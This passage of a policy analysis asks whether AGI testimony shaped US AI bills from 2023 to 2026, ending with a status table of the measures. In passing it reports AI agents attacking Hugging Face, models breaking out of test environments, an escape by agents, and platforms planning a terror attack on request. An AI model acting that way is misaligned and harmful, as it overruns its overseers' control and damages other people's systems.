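The evidence of influence is stronger here than for the biological warning, but the issue had drawn attention before the hearing. Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, and current and former staff published *A Right to Warn* in June. Grassley, who had worked on whistleblower laws for decades, wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask about the agreements, nearly seven weeks before Saunders and Toner testified.

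The insiders probably influenced the bill mostly through the press and their public letter, and the hearing gave senators a fuller account of a problem they already knew about. The case for the bill did not depend on the insiders' AGI forecasts, since a member who thought AGI was a century away could still support it because employees should be able to report a stolen model.

The bill has not become law. In November 2026, Scott Wiener, a newly elected California Democrat, still listed whistleblower protection among the AI laws he wanted, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending proposals, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

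### Official texts that name AGI or superintelligence

The Senate's bipartisan working group on AI wrote in its May 2024 roadmap that people did not agree on what AGI was or when a system would count as AGI. The four senators encouraged committees to define AGI with experts' help, estimate how likely it was and how great its risks would be, and then develop a policy based on that analysis.

In its 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI working group responded cautiously to the forecasts, treating the arrival of AGI as a question for committees to study. The roadmap followed the 2023 hearings, but the group drew mainly on its own closed forums, where company leaders had also spoken. Neither Altman nor Amodei had given a date for AGI at the hearings. If executives persuaded the group to take AGI seriously, they probably did so in the forums.

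Hawley and Blumenthal went further in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit systems above a computing-power threshold to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. According to the bill's findings, AI is advancing towards human-level ability in nearly all domains, and testing will let Congress regulate on evidence instead of speculation. The sponsors therefore accepted the witnesses' view of where AI was heading, but wanted Congress to rely on test results instead of their forecasts.

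The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and perhaps change itself in ways that evade human control. The first two parts resemble the definition of AGI that Saunders gave the same two senators a year earlier. His testimony may have influenced the bill, but OpenAI had published its definition in 2018, and the senators' staff could have found it online.

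Of the measures here, this one is the most likely to have come from the hearings. Its sponsors had led three of them, and it addresses the danger that their witnesses described. However, it made little progress. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows only a referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day the bill was introduced. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that, almost a year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

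Congress enacted an AGI provision in the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual defence policy law, which the president signed in December 2025. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to analyse how AI is likely to develop, including technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee must also consider what rivals are doing and how people could keep control of advanced systems. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

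The act came after Altman's and Clark's 2025 testimony, but it does not mention any witness or company forecast. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to plan for military AI, chiefly competition with China. The section is modest compared with what witnesses had requested. It requires study of AGI but places no obligation on the companies trying to build it.

The most radical proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would stop the training of advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. It counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations,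 roughly what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. The department's secretary would adjust this threshold every year.

The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent, so it would not depend on a date. Superintelligence would include AI that surpasses people in most fields and AI able to destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department could also order companies to disable dangerous systems or disconnect them from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

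Executives' warnings clearly influenced Sanders, who cited their admissions as a reason to stop them, but he was responding to their public statements. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he and Casar announced their plan on 3 September. That was nine days before Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown and almost four weeks before Kokotajlo testified. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that technology executives were also urging the United Nations to act by the time Sanders introduced the bill.

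At a hearing in June 2025, Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the ban, heard Clark give his company's forecast that powerful AI would arrive within about 18 months, and asked him about compulsory testing. Khanna now also plans a bill against AI that designs its own successors, according to Crowell & Moring. He was interested in the subject before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack alone is less likely to explain his position.

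### What prompted the bills of late 2026

Members of Congress introduced two major AI bills on 23 July 2026, within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. One bill's history predates the attack, so the attack may not have caused both, despite the timing.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June, more than a month before the attack. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they then split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The attack therefore cannot explain why the sponsors wanted audits and incident reports, though it may explain why they introduced the FRONTIER Act so soon. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the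 bill, noted that the sponsors went from draft to bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. An official in the Commerce Department would license the independent review organisations, much as Toner had suggested in 2024. The commerce secretary could suspend development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

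The resemblance to Toner's proposal is some evidence of influence, but there are other plausible sources. Congress had set up a similar body to oversee accounting firms in 2002. California, New York and Illinois had already passed safety laws for AI developers, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would make those laws federal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Companies had wanted relief from differing state laws since at least Altman's testimony in 2025. Their demand would have been a sufficient reason for a federal bill even if no witness had mentioned AGI.

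The AI Kill Switch Act, which appeared on the same day, owes more to the attack. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order this in an emergency. The headlines of *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) and *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), both from Lieu's office, link the bill to the incident. Lieu and Moran may have started drafting before OpenAI's disclosure, since a bill is hard to write in a few days.

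In September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act and cited the Hugging Face attack as their example. The bill would have NIST develop ways for organisations to track their AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

Hawley outlined his liability plan in the *Washington Post* on 29 September, the day before Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn and Painter testified to his subcommittee, so their testimony did not prompt it. The hearing did give him an opportunity to promote it. A week later he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

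The bill would extend the federal law against computer hacking in two ways. Someone who knowingly ran an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said this would force company heads "to develop responsibly or face prison time". Both senators justified the bill with cyberattacks that had already happened, so neither needed a forecast. Hawley had refused to endorse one at the hearing.

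Three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, objected that the industry was policing itself even though its models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited recent incidents and the growing number of warnings from experts, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, spoke of clear rules and outside checks but did not mention incidents or warnings. The act would impose civil penalties, allow emergency orders against dangerous models and leave states free to pass stricter laws. Mark Warner proposed a different SAFE AI Act in July.

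Only one of these bills responds explicitly to insiders' warnings about the pace of AI. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI, the government's testing centre, to track how well AI systems research and develop their successors. The office of Rep. Whitesides, a California Democrat who co-leads the bill, calls it a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the public statement that AI company employees signed in July.

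In the clearest case of insiders influencing a bill, legislators learned of the employees' concern from an open letter, not a hearing. The bill concerns automated AI research, as Kokotajlo's forecast did, but it is much milder than his request. It would measure the automation of research but not limit it. His request would also have required such measurement.

Companies also influenced legislation by drafting it. In October, Anthropic's representatives privately offered members of Congress their own bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's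 control, and a federal judge would have to order the suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

If Congress adopts some of that text, people may not be able to tell how much came from Amodei's public warnings and how much from his lobbyists. The draft covers the same biological risk he described in 2023, so the warning and the lobbying would support each other.

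By mid-September, Senate negotiators had drafted a broader package that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried the result would let the industry police itself. Senators left for the election without advancing a package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

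### Chip controls and power supplies

Congress came closer to granting some of the requests from witnesses who wanted America to win the race. Clark asked in June 2025 for tighter limits on sales of advanced chips to China. Six months later the Trump administration instead agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

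In November 2026 leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the next defence act. The immediate cause was a scandal at Nvidia over reports that US officials suspected a woman close to Huang of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump had urged Nvidia's board to bring Huang back as chief executive, and Lau and colleagues write that his return added momentum to the campaign for restrictions. Clark's argument had been available to legislators for 17 months and gave them a reason for the controls, but most of the new pressure came from the scandal.

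Altman had asked for faster permits so that companies could build power supplies and data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change the federal permitting process. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would also protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres, so senators could have supported it because they worried about household bills, without wanting to speed up AGI.

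### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

That figure is weak evidence of concern about AGI because the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, a visible and present concern. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* attributed a new Senate bill by Warner and two other Democrats to both executives' alarm about rogue agents and voters' anxiety. Members who heard from both groups would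 have found it hard to say which mattered more.

The result has already affected legislation. By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, though Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require companies to disclose and audit AI systems that help build their successors. The subject of Kokotajlo's forecast thus entered a leading bill two months after he testified. But the employees' letter, Amodei's essays and the Democrats' victory all came between June's draft and this version, so his testimony cannot be the only cause of the change.

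The incidents and the election also produced new institutions. More than two dozen House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. They cited the attack on Hugging Face and a separate escape by Anthropic's agents, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee, began preparing hearings because the four most-used AI platforms had all planned a terrorist attack in the United States when government investigators asked them to, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

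Democrats still lack the votes to pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Democrats will be 31 votes short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. Any bill that has not passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

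### Which measures became law

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Date | Evidence that testimony influenced it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | July 2023 | None from Amodei's hearing, which came later | Expired in January 2025 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Good for its general content, weak for the biological forecast | Never became a single bill |
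| Senate working group's roadmap | May 2024 | Weak; the group relied on closed forums | Report without legal force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Moderate, but Grassley was already investigating | Not law |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 2025 | None from AGI forecasts | Law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Fairly good; its authors led three hearings | Not law |
| AGI steering committee in the defence act | December 2025 | Possible, but not documented | Law |
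| AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | Weak; the Hugging Face attack is the likelier cause | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Some resemblance to Toner's proposals | In committee; Trahan is reworking it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Weak; Sanders relied on public warnings | In committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | October 2026 | None; Hawley outlined it before the hearing | Not law |
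| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | 2026 | None; it answers the employees' letter | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | November 2026 | Weak; incidents and experts' warnings | Outline only |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, and requires websites to remove them quickly. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list from June that omits the defence act. Klobuchar, who asked witnesses mostly about faked videos and journalists' pay, was one of its two main Senate sponsors. Congress therefore acted first on a harm that legislators could show one another, as Mitchell and Harris had wanted.

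### Did testimony set the agenda?

The texts broadly support the reading that the witnesses put AGI on Congress's agenda. In 2024, senators wanted committees to define AGI. In 2025, two senators proposed compulsory testing with superintelligence in mind, and by the autumn of 2026 members in both chambers wanted to ban it. Obernolte and Lieu, who introduced the whistleblower bill in the House in 2025, were lead sponsors of the FRONTIER and Kill Switch Acts a year later. So at least some legislators were working on the witnesses' concerns before the summer's attack.

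The timing does not fit well with the view that the forecasts shaped legislation. Altman, Amodei, Saunders and Clark gave their forecasts between 2023 and 2025, but the largest group of safety bills came after July 2026. If a forecast of danger within two to three years had been enough to move Congress, those bills should have come much sooner. This view also depends heavily on Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. Most of the 2026 bills came from House members who had not attended the Senate hearings, and their sponsors cited incidents, public warnings or the need for clear rules, not testimony.

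There is more direct evidence for the opposite reading, that Congress quoted the forecasts but did little. The one law that mentions AGI requires a report. The 11 bills that made up most of Obernolte and Trahan's package had cleared the House Science Committee by September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor.

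Members of Congress may have believed the witnesses even though Congress passed no law. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI legislation should not be rushed, the president opposed new regulation, and the parties disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. Even a senator persuaded by Amodei would have faced these obstacles. Disbelief also poorly explains why so many members had detailed proposals ready in 2026. Obernolte and Trahan could introduce the FRONTIER Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure because they had already written the rules on audits and incidents, and witnesses had been recommending such rules to Congress since 2023.

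The two readings are partly compatible if testimony mainly supplied the ideas and the attack on Hugging Face made them urgent. That would explain why the proposals resemble the requests of 2023 and 2024 but arrived in 2026. This is hard to prove, because audits, licences and incident reports are already common in regulating aviation, medicine and finance, and staff could have copied them from those fields without hearing any testimony.

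The forecast dates had almost no visible effect on legislation. The main safety proposals apply when a model passes a threshold of computing power, when a government finds an imminent danger, or when an agent does damage, and these rules would be the same whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2045. The exception is the defence act, which directs the Pentagon to make its own assessment of where AI is heading.
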